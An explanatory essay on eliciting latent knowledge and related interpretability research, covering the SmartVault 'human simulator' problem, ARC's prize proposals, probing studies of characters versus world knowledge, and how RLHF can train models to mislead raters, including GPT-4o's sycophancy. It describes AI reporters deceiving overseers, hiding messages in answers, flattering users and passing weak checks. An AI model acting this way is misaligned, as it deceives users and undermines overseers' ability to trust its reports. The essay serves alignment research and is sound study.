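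The predictor's Bayes net is much larger, and it covers actions that the guard can't follow. Suppose it has inferred that a thief faked tonight's video and has the diamond in his bag. The guard asks whether the diamond is safe. The direct translator would answer like this:

1. Take what the predictor has inferred about the building.
2. Convert it into values for the guard's variables.
3. Answer from those values: someone has stolen the diamond.

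The human simulator would take a different route:

1. Take only the actions and the video, including the part the predictor has predicted.
2. Infer the guard's variables from these, as the guard would.
3. Answer from those values: the diamond is safe.

The direct translator fills in what the guard should believe, and the human simulator fills in what the guard would believe after watching the video.

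The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the guard's. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the guard has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The translator looks up the diamond's coordinates and picks the guard's value that matches them, so the guard doesn't have to learn any new concepts.

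### Why training may not tell them apart

Suppose people label 1,000 easy questions for training, and 100 later scenes in the vault include tampering that no human could detect.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with 1,000 correct labels | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Matches if people got 10 of the labels wrong | 990 | 1,000 |
| True answers in 100 scenes of undetectable tampering | 100 | 0 |

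With perfect labels, both reporters get the same score, so training doesn't favor either. With 10 wrong labels, training favors the human simulator. This assumes that the mistakes are systematic, for instance because people always mistake a certain reflection for the diamond. Neither reporter could predict random labeling errors. The last row assumes that the predictor modeled every scene correctly, since a direct translator can't report what the predictor has missed.

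If training produces the human simulator, asking it questions gives no protection. A plan that loses the diamond but fakes the video gets the same answers as a plan that keeps the diamond, and the search will choose the first plan whenever it scores even slightly better.

Christiano and colleagues think people can probably deal with labelling mistakes. For example, training could penalize an answer only when a human is confident that another answer is better, and an AI critic could point out how the human might be wrong. They note that Yudkowsky considers bad labels a more serious obstacle than they do. They focus on the case with perfect labels because that case remains a problem however careful the labellers are. A training method that reliably favoured the direct translator in that case would probably also tolerate a few mistakes.

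### A reporter that reasons better than any human

One way to train against the human simulator is to label scenes that would fool it. Christiano and colleagues imagine a human operator who runs the vault, tries to deceive a human observer and then labels what really happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator comes up with flaws 7, 9 and 42, and uses flaw 9. The observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that the video is real. A reporter that copies the observer's reasoning gives the wrong answer and is penalized in training.

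A stronger bad reporter passes this test. It uses all the computation it has to infer the variables in the human's model, rather than copying the observer's reasoning. It checks all hundred flaws and finds that someone used number 9. If the predictor understood the trick well enough to predict the video, this reporter should be able to find it too. It misses the operator's tricks only when the predictor does, and then the direct translator also gets them wrong, so both reporters again have the same score.

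What a human would believe differs from what is true when the AI uses a trick that isn't in the human's model. Christiano and colleagues suggest an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no human knows about. The stronger reporter rules out every form of tampering a human could have considered and reports that the diamond is safe.

This reporter reasons far better than a human, but it still reaches the conclusions that an ideally thorough human would reach from the same video and actions. A reporter can therefore be a human simulator however well it reasons. It is limited by the evidence it starts with and the variables it can use to explain that evidence.

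The human simulator has a weakness, because some inferences are too hard for any computer. If the operator encrypted a message, no reporter could recover it from the video by trying every possibility. The direct translator might reuse work the predictor has already done, so a set of very hard scenes could give it an advantage. Christiano and colleagues consider this promising, but they don't know how to make sure the scenes would be hard only for the human simulator.

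People could also try to learn more, so that their own model includes the transistors. AI assistants could help by proposing and testing ideas. But training a network to predict something may take much less computation than finding an explanation that people can understand. For instance, a future version of AlphaFold might need far less computation to train than a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does. People could then still fail to understand some tricks, even with the best model they had learned.

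### Reasoning without the predictor

Some people who have worked on ELK think a "human simulator" fails because it does its own reasoning when it should look up what the predictor has already inferred. They don't think the fault is an aim to please people, as the name may suggest. If every training label is correct, a reporter could learn either to predict the labeller's opinion or just to work out the answer. Predicting the opinion takes the same reasoning plus an extra step, so there's little reason to expect it. But a reporter that tries to work out the answer from the video will also miss the hidden theft.

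On this account, such a reporter needn't represent a human. It might use concepts that no human has, and answer some questions somewhat better than people do and others worse. Training on questions that people can answer teaches it to answer questions of roughly that difficulty. Giving it a better goal wouldn't help, because it never learned to use the part of the network that has the information.

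If the labels contain systematic errors, a reporter that accurately models the labeller scores better than one that tells the truth. A reporter that uses the predictor may still not report the truth, because a predictor that has learned about people may contain a variable for what the guard will believe, and the reporter could read that variable instead of the one for where the diamond is. The two variables would match on every easy scene.

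Christiano and colleagues raise the same doubt about large language models. As these models become harder to understand, it may become unclear whether they are reporting what they have inferred or only predicting what a human would say.

### Penalizing the wrong kind of reporter

If two reporters give the same answers in training, developers have to choose between them by how they work. They can do this with a regularizer, a penalty added to the training loss. Christiano and colleagues first consider a penalty on complexity. This seems to favor the direct translator, because it needs only the dictionary, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a human reasons.

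But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts get further from ours. Their example is the Game of Life, the grid of cells that janus also uses. Suppose the predictor tracks every cell, while people see only how many cells are alive in each large block and infer objects from the changing totals. The human simulator needs rules for how these objects behave, such as "this kind moves diagonally". The direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object. If the objects are big enough, the patterns take more space to store than the rules, so the penalty favours the human simulator.

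Another penalty uses the order of the predictor's computations. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, so developers could penalize reporters that depend on late results. This fails if a careful robber first fakes the camera feed, then steals the diamond only if he can do so undetected. After he fakes the feed, the predictor hasn't yet computed whether he will steal the diamond, but it is already clear that the guard will believe it is safe. A reporter penalized for using later results can answer at that point that the diamond is safe.

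### The 2022 prize proposals

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. A proposal earned a prize if it got past all the counterexamples ARC had already listed. ARC then described a new counterexample to each of the main families of proposals.

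Several proposals rely on the fact that two different events can produce the same video. The human simulator gives the same answers about both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories a human would find possible, which would make its answers vary without making them more accurate.

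A better version rewards answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Random stories shouldn't help with that, but the reporter could still hide information for the second AI in its choice of words. Developers can block this by allowing only short answers and checking that they are consistent, but some details will remain that nobody can check. The reporter's answer about the far side of the Moon, for example, could carry a message about something else. Where tampering is possible, even the answer about tampering could carry such a message.

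Sam Marks proposed penalizing sudden changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose that in a series of robberies, the thief blocks the camera with a screen showing a film of the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up in the first robbery and half as long in each later one, until in the tenth it goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers for the ninth and tenth robberies, while the human simulator reports a theft only in the ninth. The penalty works only if similar events have similar representations inside the predictor. If the predictor stores its conclusions as something like sentences, adding "not" barely changes the network's internal state but greatly changes what it represents, so the direct translator's answers would also change suddenly.

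In Abram Demski's proposal, developers find the smallest edit to the predictor's state that changes the reporter's answer to "the diamond is gone", rerun the rest of the predictor's calculation, and ask further questions. If the reporter reads the predictor's variable for the diamond, its other answers should fit a world without the diamond, but if it only simulates a human watching the video, they probably won't. The counterexample is a reporter that interprets one small part of the predictor's state as a message to the simulated human. The smallest edit then just inserts the message "suppose the diamond is gone", and the reporter answers as a human would after watching the video and accepting the message.

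Other entrants proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more complex predictors. Direct translation may be the easiest method for the first predictor, and each later reporter would need only a small update. However, a predictor might acquire an entirely new way of making predictions, and the reporter would then have to learn a whole new translation at once. Adding a human simulator for the new part could be simpler, but the resulting reporter's answers would be true about some things and match human beliefs about others.

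A different approach makes the predictor depend on the translation. The predictor would describe its state in human terms to a second model, which would reason with the human's concepts and send back its conclusions. One entry, *elk contest submission route understanding through the human*, argues that a human simulator would lose information at this step and make the predicted video worse, so training should favour the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center replies that the predictor could also get help by giving a false description. It might describe an imaginary computer in the corner of the vault, running a calculation that the predictor needs. The second model would do the calculation to work out what happens next, but its picture of the vault would have almost nothing to do with the real one.

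These counterexamples show that the proposals could fail, not that they usually would. ARC wants a method that works however capable AI systems become, so it rejects a method if it can describe any plausible predictor for which the method fails. Many of the counterexamples also assume that direct translation is much more complex than human simulation. Nobody has shown this is true of real models, and a method that ARC rejected might work well on them.

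For practical use, Christiano and colleagues suggest training many different reporters and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. Suppose 19 reporters report that the diamond is safe and one reports that it is gone, although all 20 gave the same answers in training. The dissenting answer is not one a human would have given, so that reporter is more likely to be using the predictor's information. Requiring the reporters to agree would have the opposite effect if most of them were human simulators. The method stops working if training has rewarded any reporter for raising alarms.

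### Theory since the prizes

When the ELK report came out, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) later ruled out one kind of guarantee. It describes the ELK problem using causal influence diagrams, which resemble Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and for the score that training rewards.

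The main example is a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, but the system may be able to infer it from its effect on the other measurements. The developers can check an answer about rainfall against the report, but they can't check an answer about sunshine this way, so the score can't depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

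Friedl and colleagues call a variable latent if the person asking the question can't observe it, whether or not the AI can. The AI may know more than the person even when both have the same data. In one of their examples, a drone sends its operator all its laser measurements. The drone can use them to work out the shapes of nearby objects, but the operator can't interpret them.

There is a proof that no training strategy can guarantee an honest agent if it relies on feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour, even if all the feedback is correct. The strategy may instead produce an agent that simulates whatever process evaluates its answers. The SmartVault example shows why this is plausible, because if two reporters behave identically in training, feedback on their behaviour can't distinguish between them.

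In the weather example, the two kinds of agent can also start to give different answers later. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always reads zero. If the developers check answers against a second weather station, the best-scoring answer is an estimate based on the other measurements or on how windy the place usually is. If they check against the jammed gauge, the best-scoring answer is "no wind", even in a gale.

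The theorem is about certainty, so it doesn't show that honest agents are unlikely. Friedl and colleagues also find conditions under which correct feedback gives an agent an incentive to answer honestly. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that use the model's internals, such as penalties on how a reporter works or probes that read facts from the model's activations. Honesty here means reporting what the agent believes, so an honest agent can still be wrong.

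*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model with evaluators of varying quality and telling it how good each one is. At deployment, developers would ask for answers that suit an ideal evaluator. The hope is that the model has learned how answers change as evaluators improve, and can use its latent knowledge to extend that pattern to the ideal evaluator.

The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea among the 2022 proposals. If the training data doesn't include ratings of how good each evaluator was, the model may learn to simulate an evaluator only slightly better than any it has seen, who could still miss some kinds of tampering. If the data does include ratings, the model has to respond to a rating that never appeared in training, and may treat it as a mistake, as it might a request for an essay that scored 140 out of 100.

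## What such a model represents: the character, the author, the reader or the world

The ELK proposals assume that a network contains information its answers don't reveal, and researchers have looked for such information in real language models. Their results also bear on what it means to call a model a simulator, which people have interpreted in two ways.

### Two readings of "simulator"

On the weak reading, the simulation is the growing text, and the model is only the rule that extends it. A reader commenting on *Simulators* calls this the correct interpretation of "GPT is a simulator". This reading makes almost no claim about what happens inside the network.

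The strong reading is that the network internally simulates the people or the world behind the text. The comment calls this a mistake and gives the example of believing that GPT represents the physical state of the Earth, runs it forward and gets the next token from the result. The comment also calls it a mistake to believe that when GPT talks like a person, a sentient simulated person inside it is doing the thinking.

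Another commenter compares the difference to two ways of forecasting the weather. A conventional forecasting program divides the atmosphere into small cells and calculates how they affect one another. On the weak reading, a language model is like GraphCast, a DeepMind system that learned patterns in past weather and applies them to today's.

Habryka doubts the strong reading even for human characters, because actors do much more than simulate the people they play. Actors may study the period, use their own knowledge to solve a character's problem, and then work out how the character could have reached the answer. Similarly, a network that writes a detective's lines might identify the murderer first and then make up the detective's reasoning.

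There are many possibilities between these readings. A network could keep track of a few facts about the archmage, such as his mood and what he has heard about the river, without simulating him. Most of the experiments test for something like this.

### Reviews of films that don't exist

*You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating*, a short post about ChatGPT, describes asking it to review made-up films in the voices of famously truthful characters. The post argues that if ChatGPT were simulating these characters, they would admit that they had never heard of the films. Instead, ChatGPT wrote the reviews. The post attributes this to the training text, where answers are common and "never heard of it" is rare, because people rarely write online about films they haven't seen or ask about films that don't exist.

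ChatGPT also declined to make up details about an imaginary website, but it invented them when asked to compare the site with a second imaginary one. The post explains this in the same way, since online comparisons normally come from people who know both sites.

The best reply is that ChatGPT may be simulating Spock, the truthful Vulcan from *Star Trek*, in a world where the film is real. Spock is fictional too, so the request already assumes a fictional world, and the film can be real there as well. Another reader points out that if you ask for Spock's review of a book called "Warp Drives for Dummies", you obviously want the contents made up.

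This reply makes the weak reading fit the output, but only once the output is known. If Spock had said he'd never heard of the film, that could have been a simulation of Spock in our world. To predict which Spock will appear, you need to know how people usually ask for reviews and write them, which was the post's point. The person who replied partly concedes this and suggests using the simulator idea for inspiration but setting it aside for detailed analysis.

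We can't judge the strong reading from the reviews, because a network that simulated Spock's evening at the cinema could write the same review as one that filled in typical phrases. The reviews also don't show whether the network represented the title as unfamiliar while Spock claimed to have seen the film.

### How a probe works

A network turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, and computes a new list at every layer. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a particular fact from these numbers.

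To make a truth probe, researchers run the network on statements they know to be true or false and record the activations at the last token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. They then find a weight for each number, and a constant to add to the weighted sum, so that the totals best separate the true statements from the false ones. Suppose the list had only three numbers, the weights were 1.5, −1 and 0, and the constant was −1. Activations of (2, 0, 1) would give a total of 2, and activations of (0, 1, 1) would give −2. The logistic function converts these totals into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 that the statement is true.

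If the probe also works on new statements, the activations contain something that correlates with truth, which could be truth itself or, say, how familiar a statement sounds. The network might not use it, so researchers often add the probe's weights to the activations, or subtract them, and check whether the output changes as expected. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cautions that even a successful edit shows only that a representation affects behaviour, not that the model has introspective access to it. A probe that stayed accurate on questions nobody could check would be a simple kind of direct translator.

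*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used a related tool, a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate features without labels. Some of these features detect whether the model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. Changing them could make a chat model refuse questions about familiar names or invent details about unfamiliar ones. The experiment didn't cover reviews written in character, but ChatGPT may have had similar features that marked the reviewed films as unfamiliar. If so, the network had information that the reviewer it was playing lacked.

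### The board and the players in a chess model

The record of a chess game describes a world, the board, and has two authors, the players. Researchers can check what a network represents about the board and the players, because the moves determine the position on the board and Lichess publishes the players' ratings.

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small models on 16 million Lichess games. The models learned only to predict the next character of the written moves, without being given the rules. Karvonen then trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as empty or as holding one of the twelve kinds of piece. The best probes on the larger model classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Probes on a copy of the network with random parameters were correct for 74.7%, so only the difference between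 these figures is evidence of learning.

Another probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the random network.

Karvonen also edited the model's representation of the board. He found a piece the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations, leaving the written moves unchanged. After the edit, 92% of the model's moves were legal on a board without the piece. Without the edit, only 40.5% were legal on that board, and the illegal moves were usually made with the missing piece.

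To get a direction for skill, he took the average activations from 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average from 2,000 games by weak ones. He then had the larger model play the weakest level of Stockfish, with this direction added, subtracted or left alone. The win rates, which count a draw as half a win, were:

| Start of the game | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
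| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The random moves seem to have made the model predict the moves of bad players. The skill probe classified 99.4% of games with such openings as played by weak players, and if Steiner's argument about beginners' blunders is right, the model should then play badly. Adding the skill direction restored much of the model's ability without teaching it any chess. This is strong evidence that a model can have an ability that the player it depicts lacks.

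The experiment shows that the model represents a world and at least one quality of the authors. But it falls well short of supporting the strong reading, because a model can estimate a player's skill without simulating the player's thinking.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested ordinary language models on sequences from artificial processes with hidden states. One such process could be a machine that prints letters and switches between hidden settings. Settings A and B both print X next, but A then prints Y and B prints Z. A model could predict X without tracking the setting, but it would need to track it to predict the letter after X.

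An ideal observer would assign a probability to each setting and update it after every letter. The researchers trained probes that successfully decoded these probabilities from the model's activations. They also checked whether the probes were picking up only the model's next-token predictions. For one process, the observer's probabilities and the next-token predictions carry the same information, and the activations showed nothing beyond it, as expected.

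This gives more support to the strong reading, since the models track something about the process behind the text. But they represent what a well-informed reader would believe about the machine, which they could do without running a copy of it. The machines are also much simpler than people.

### A model that answers as Alice or Bob

In chess, Karvonen made a model play better than the players it had inferred. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues asked whether a model that gives a character's wrong answers still represents the right ones. They fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve tasks, making 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.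 For 316 + 249, Alice accepts 565 and Bob accepts 665.

The researchers trained probes on the Alice prompts and tested them on the Bob prompts. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random true example a higher score than a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The best type of probe recovered 89% of a gap between two reference scores, both measured against the correct answers:

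- The lower score, 0.53, came from probes trained to predict Bob's answers from the last layer on Bob prompts.
- The upper score, 0.89, came from probes trained to predict the correct answers from the last layer on Alice prompts.

Closing 89% of that gap gives an AUROC of about 0.85. It doesn't mean the probes answered 89% of the questions correctly. When the researchers trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, the best type of probe recovered 75% of a similar gap.

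Probes on the middle layers usually kept tracking the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked whatever the model was about to output. This fits Habryka's actor, who works out the answer first and then adapts it to the role, but it doesn't prove that the network works in this order.

So the network does represent correct answers that Bob doesn't give. It is less clear whether the network represents them as facts about the world or as what Alice would say, because Alice is always right. Before running the experiment, Mallen and colleagues considered that a network might keep every character's knowledge available, whichever character is speaking. To distinguish what Alice would say from what is true, an experimenter would need to make Alice wrong about some things.

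Mallen and colleagues also trained the models to give the right answers as Alice. They acknowledge that a model might always use a method that departs from the truth only on questions nobody can check. ARC's human simulator is a model of this kind, and the experiment doesn't show that probes would work on it.

### When a probe finds someone's opinion

Researchers can't label questions whose answers they don't know. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) therefore proposed contrast-consistent search, a way of finding knowledge without labels. It completes each question with both possible answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two versions probabilities adding up to 1, with one high and the other low. The hope was that few things in a network besides knowledge would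 behave this way.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of a question can meet these conditions perfectly. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 whenever the question has an even number of letters, and "No" a probability of 1 otherwise. The two probabilities would always add up to 1, but they would not depend on which answer is correct.

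They then tested whether such probes occur in practice, using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and a set of film reviews. To each review they added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. This Alice is unrelated to the truthful one in the quirky models. Contrast-consistent search and two other methods that use no labels detected Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive. A probe trained on labelled reviews still worked, so the activations still contained the right answer.

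The experiment shows that these methods can mistake an opinion for knowledge, but it isn't good evidence that the network represents Alice. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one in the answer being tested.

A further experiment did not state Alice's opinion. The prompt gave examples in which she classified texts by topic, but always gave the wrong answer for companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted Alice's answer instead of the correct one. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values. The other two methods still mostly found the correct topic. This is better evidence that the model represents a character, though a simple rule such as "reverse the answer for companies" would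 produce the same result.

Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to have the same difficulty. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet. Each set of beliefs may be about as consistent as the model's own knowledge.

### What a character believes and what the reader knows

Psychologists test whether children understand other people's beliefs by telling them a story in which a character misses an important event. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used such stories with Mistral-7B. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she isn't looking. Noor then falsely believes that the pitcher contains oat milk.

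The researchers trained separate probes to predict what the character believes and what is true in the story. Each probe read the output of one of the network's attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in the text. Probes on many heads could predict what was true, but on most heads they predicted the character's belief no better than chance. On a small group of heads in the middle layers, they predicted the belief with over 80% accuracy.

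Mistral answered only 33% of questions correctly when the character had a false belief. When the researchers pushed its activations towards the pattern for "true for the character, false in the story", its accuracy on these questions rose to 66%, but its accuracy on stories where the character had seen everything fell from 95% to 85%. Pushing the activations in a random direction made almost no difference. Mistral therefore seems to have used its representation of the character's belief, but not enough to answer well without the intervention.

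Zhu and colleagues describe the all-seeing view as the model's own belief. It could equally be the reader's, because the story tells the reader about the swap. An experimenter could separate the reader's belief from the facts of the story by using an unreliable narrator, who would lead the reader to believe one thing while clues in the text pointed to another.

Researchers later found similar representations in other models. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that in a model that handles video, many attention heads track a character's beliefs about events in a simple grid world. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), based on experiments with models including Llama-3-70B, proposes a mechanism that resembles looking up an entry in a table more than simulating a mind. When a character puts something in a container, the network links markers for the character,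 the container and the contents. When a later question mentions that character and container, the network uses the link to find the marker for the contents, then uses that marker to retrieve the right word.

Models' representations of a character's beliefs are also less reliable than their representations of the all-seeing view. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the all-seeing view stays fairly stable when a prompt is reworded, while representations of other people's beliefs can shift even with changes that shouldn't matter.

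### Playing Darwin without believing him

Noor's story is in the third person, so the model never has to speak as her. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested models that speak as the character. The characters were ten historical figures and five general types from past eras, and each was matched with false statements they would have accepted. For Darwin, one was that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves. A truth probe scored the statements on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

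Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character made it identify itself as the character 98% of the time, but raised the probe's scores for the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When one of these beliefs was inserted as the model's own answer and followed by "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," the model stood by it 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true statements that the character would also have accepted. It often backed down while staying in character. Prompts alone likewise changed the model's answers much more than the probe's scores.

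More intensive character training raised the scores by about 0.12, and the model then defended the false beliefs 62% of the time. The largest shift came from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which can make a model behave harmfully in unrelated areas. That model's scores for false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised their perpetrators rose by 0.28. Two models can therefore play a part about equally firmly even though their representations of truth have shifted by different amounts.

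After ordinary role-play training, then, the model seems to keep modern knowledge that the Darwin it plays lacks. The researchers caution that their probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. Even after the fine-tuning, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43, well above the average false statement, so plausibility probably affects the score. The researchers also found a direction that separates false statements people in the character's era accepted from ones they rejected. This direction was almost unrelated to the one for truth, which suggests that the network represents what people in Darwin's time believed separately from what is true.

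### Directions for characters

Researchers can find directions for personality much as Karvonen found one for chess skill. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) describes how to find one for altruism. A model answers the same questions under prompts that encourage altruism and prompts that discourage it. The researchers average the activations over each answer, then subtract the average for the less altruistic answers from the average for the more altruistic ones.

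*The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied a similar method to 240 traits, such as "dramatic" and "acerbic", and also mapped whole characters. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on such experiments, describes how researchers had models answer questions as 275 characters, including an analyst, a ghost and a bohemian. They represented each character as a point in the space of the models' activations. A few directions accounted for most of the differences between the points. The main one tracked how close a character was to the model's usual assistant, and it was much the same in all three models tested. When the researchers pushed base models along this direction, the models produced helpful human characters and agreeable traits more often, so part of this structure seems to exist before post-training.

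These directions are good evidence that networks represent characters, at least as a set of broad qualities. They can't show whether a network simulates a character's thoughts from one sentence to the next, because each direction is an average over whole answers. They also don't show whether the model represents facts that the ghost doesn't know.

A direction found for a character may actually describe an author. *Language Models as Agent Models* gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what else someone who believes this would believe. In an essay, that person is the author. In a whodunit, the author knows who the murderer is long before the detective does. But in these experiments the model answered in the character's own voice, so they did not separate the character's beliefs from the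 author's.

An experimenter could distinguish the author's knowledge from a character's by having a model write a murder mystery and probing its activations halfway through for the murderer's identity. If the probe predicted the ending while the detective was still guessing, the network would be representing something the author knows and the detective doesn't. The probe might also find nothing, because the model may not have chosen a murderer yet, just as the chatbot in the game of twenty questions hadn't settled on an object before it had to name one.

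## How later training changes whose expectations are met

A base model gives a murder mystery whatever ending its training text makes likely. In post-training, developers also reward the model for answers that people approve of or that pass an automatic check. These standards can favour different answers when people's expectations are wrong.

Suppose a user asks for a short program to find the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value of the sorted list, or the average of the two middle values if the list has even length. The obvious program sorts the list and picks an item from the middle, so it gives the wrong answer for most lists of even length. Suppose 60% of the programs for this task on the web make this mistake and the other 40% are correct. Suppose also that raters who only glance at the programs approve of the obvious one 90% of the time and the correct one 80%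 of the time, because the correct one is longer and harder to follow.

| What training rewards | Best strategy | Share of correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting web pages | Match the proportions on the web | 40% |
| Winning approval | Always write the obvious program | 0% |
| Passing tests on odd and even lists | Always write the correct program | 100% |
| Passing tests on odd lists only | Write either program | Anything from 0% to 100% |

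Log loss is lowest when the model matches the frequencies in the text, but training on approval rewards the highest average rating. Suppose the obvious program gets an average approval of 0.9 and the alternative gets 0.8. If the model writes the obvious program with probability p, its average approval is 0.9p + 0.8(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1. A slight preference among raters can therefore lead the model to write the same program every time. In practice, developers usually also penalize large changes from the model's earlier behaviour, so training stops short of this extreme.

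A language model is first trained to predict what people wrote. Later training may reward answers that raters approve of, based on what they believe after reading them, or answers that pass an automatic check. The check applies a rule that somebody programmed, which may be better or worse than a rater's judgement.

### Wrong answers that became harder to catch

Developers usually train a language model on people's approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the ratings. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Scoring answers this way costs much less than paying a person to rate every one.

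In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models better at a task or only better at convincing people. In a reading test, a model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and wrote an argument for its choice. In a programming test, another model wrote Python programs for difficult problems. Both models had about 7 billion parameters.

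The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which was which. The readers had three minutes per answer. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs judged correct, before | Wrong outputs judged correct, after |
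|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, rewarded by general user preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, rewarded by ratings for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. In the second row, the judges' verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time after the training, which is worse than random guessing. The ratings behind that reward came from people with no time limit, which suggests that giving raters more time doesn't solve the problem.

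The original reading model often defended one answer and then gave the other. After the training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's official tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

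There weren't enough human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so Wen and colleagues used an automatic check that rewarded programs for passing the two easiest official tests. This reward correlated with the students' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the students' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Like the test that uses only odd lists, it missed the same kinds of errors as the people it replaced. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore seems to come from the difference between the reward and actual correctness.

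ARC worried about this incentive for its reporter, since the score depends on what a person believes after looking. But a model can make a convincing mistake without having detected the error. The researchers tried a probing method that had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model deliberately trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. The probe may have measured the wrong thing, or the network may have had no record that its program was wrong, in which case there was no knowledge to elicit.

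The models were small by current standards, and the experiment covered only two kinds of task. But the judges were probably more careful than the anonymous users whose ratings developers often collect, who may spend about a minute on each answer.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, making it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

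OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time (quoted in Willison, 2025). A person who shares a weak business plan may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant and rate the reply highly. Training on that first reaction rewards the praise, even though the same person may stop believing any such replies after a week of them.

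Wen's judges missed the mistakes, but many users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days. They didn't expect it from an assistant, and OpenAI hadn't asked for it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models has an entire section against sycophancy. Training a model to win approval can therefore move it away from human expectations as well as from the truth.

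The training may not have been the only cause. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions before and after the withdrawal and found changes that could explain the flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised changes to both the training and the instructions.

### When a program checks the answer

Many tasks have answers that a program can check. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists exact-answer checkers, compilers, unit tests (which run a program on sample inputs) and proof checkers. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and a common version works like this:

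1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, say eight.
2. A checker gives each attempt 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose two pass, so the average is 0.25.
3. The training program subtracts the average from each score, leaving 0.75 for the two that passed and −0.25 for the rest.
4. It makes the tokens in the attempts with positive scores more likely and the tokens in the others less likely.

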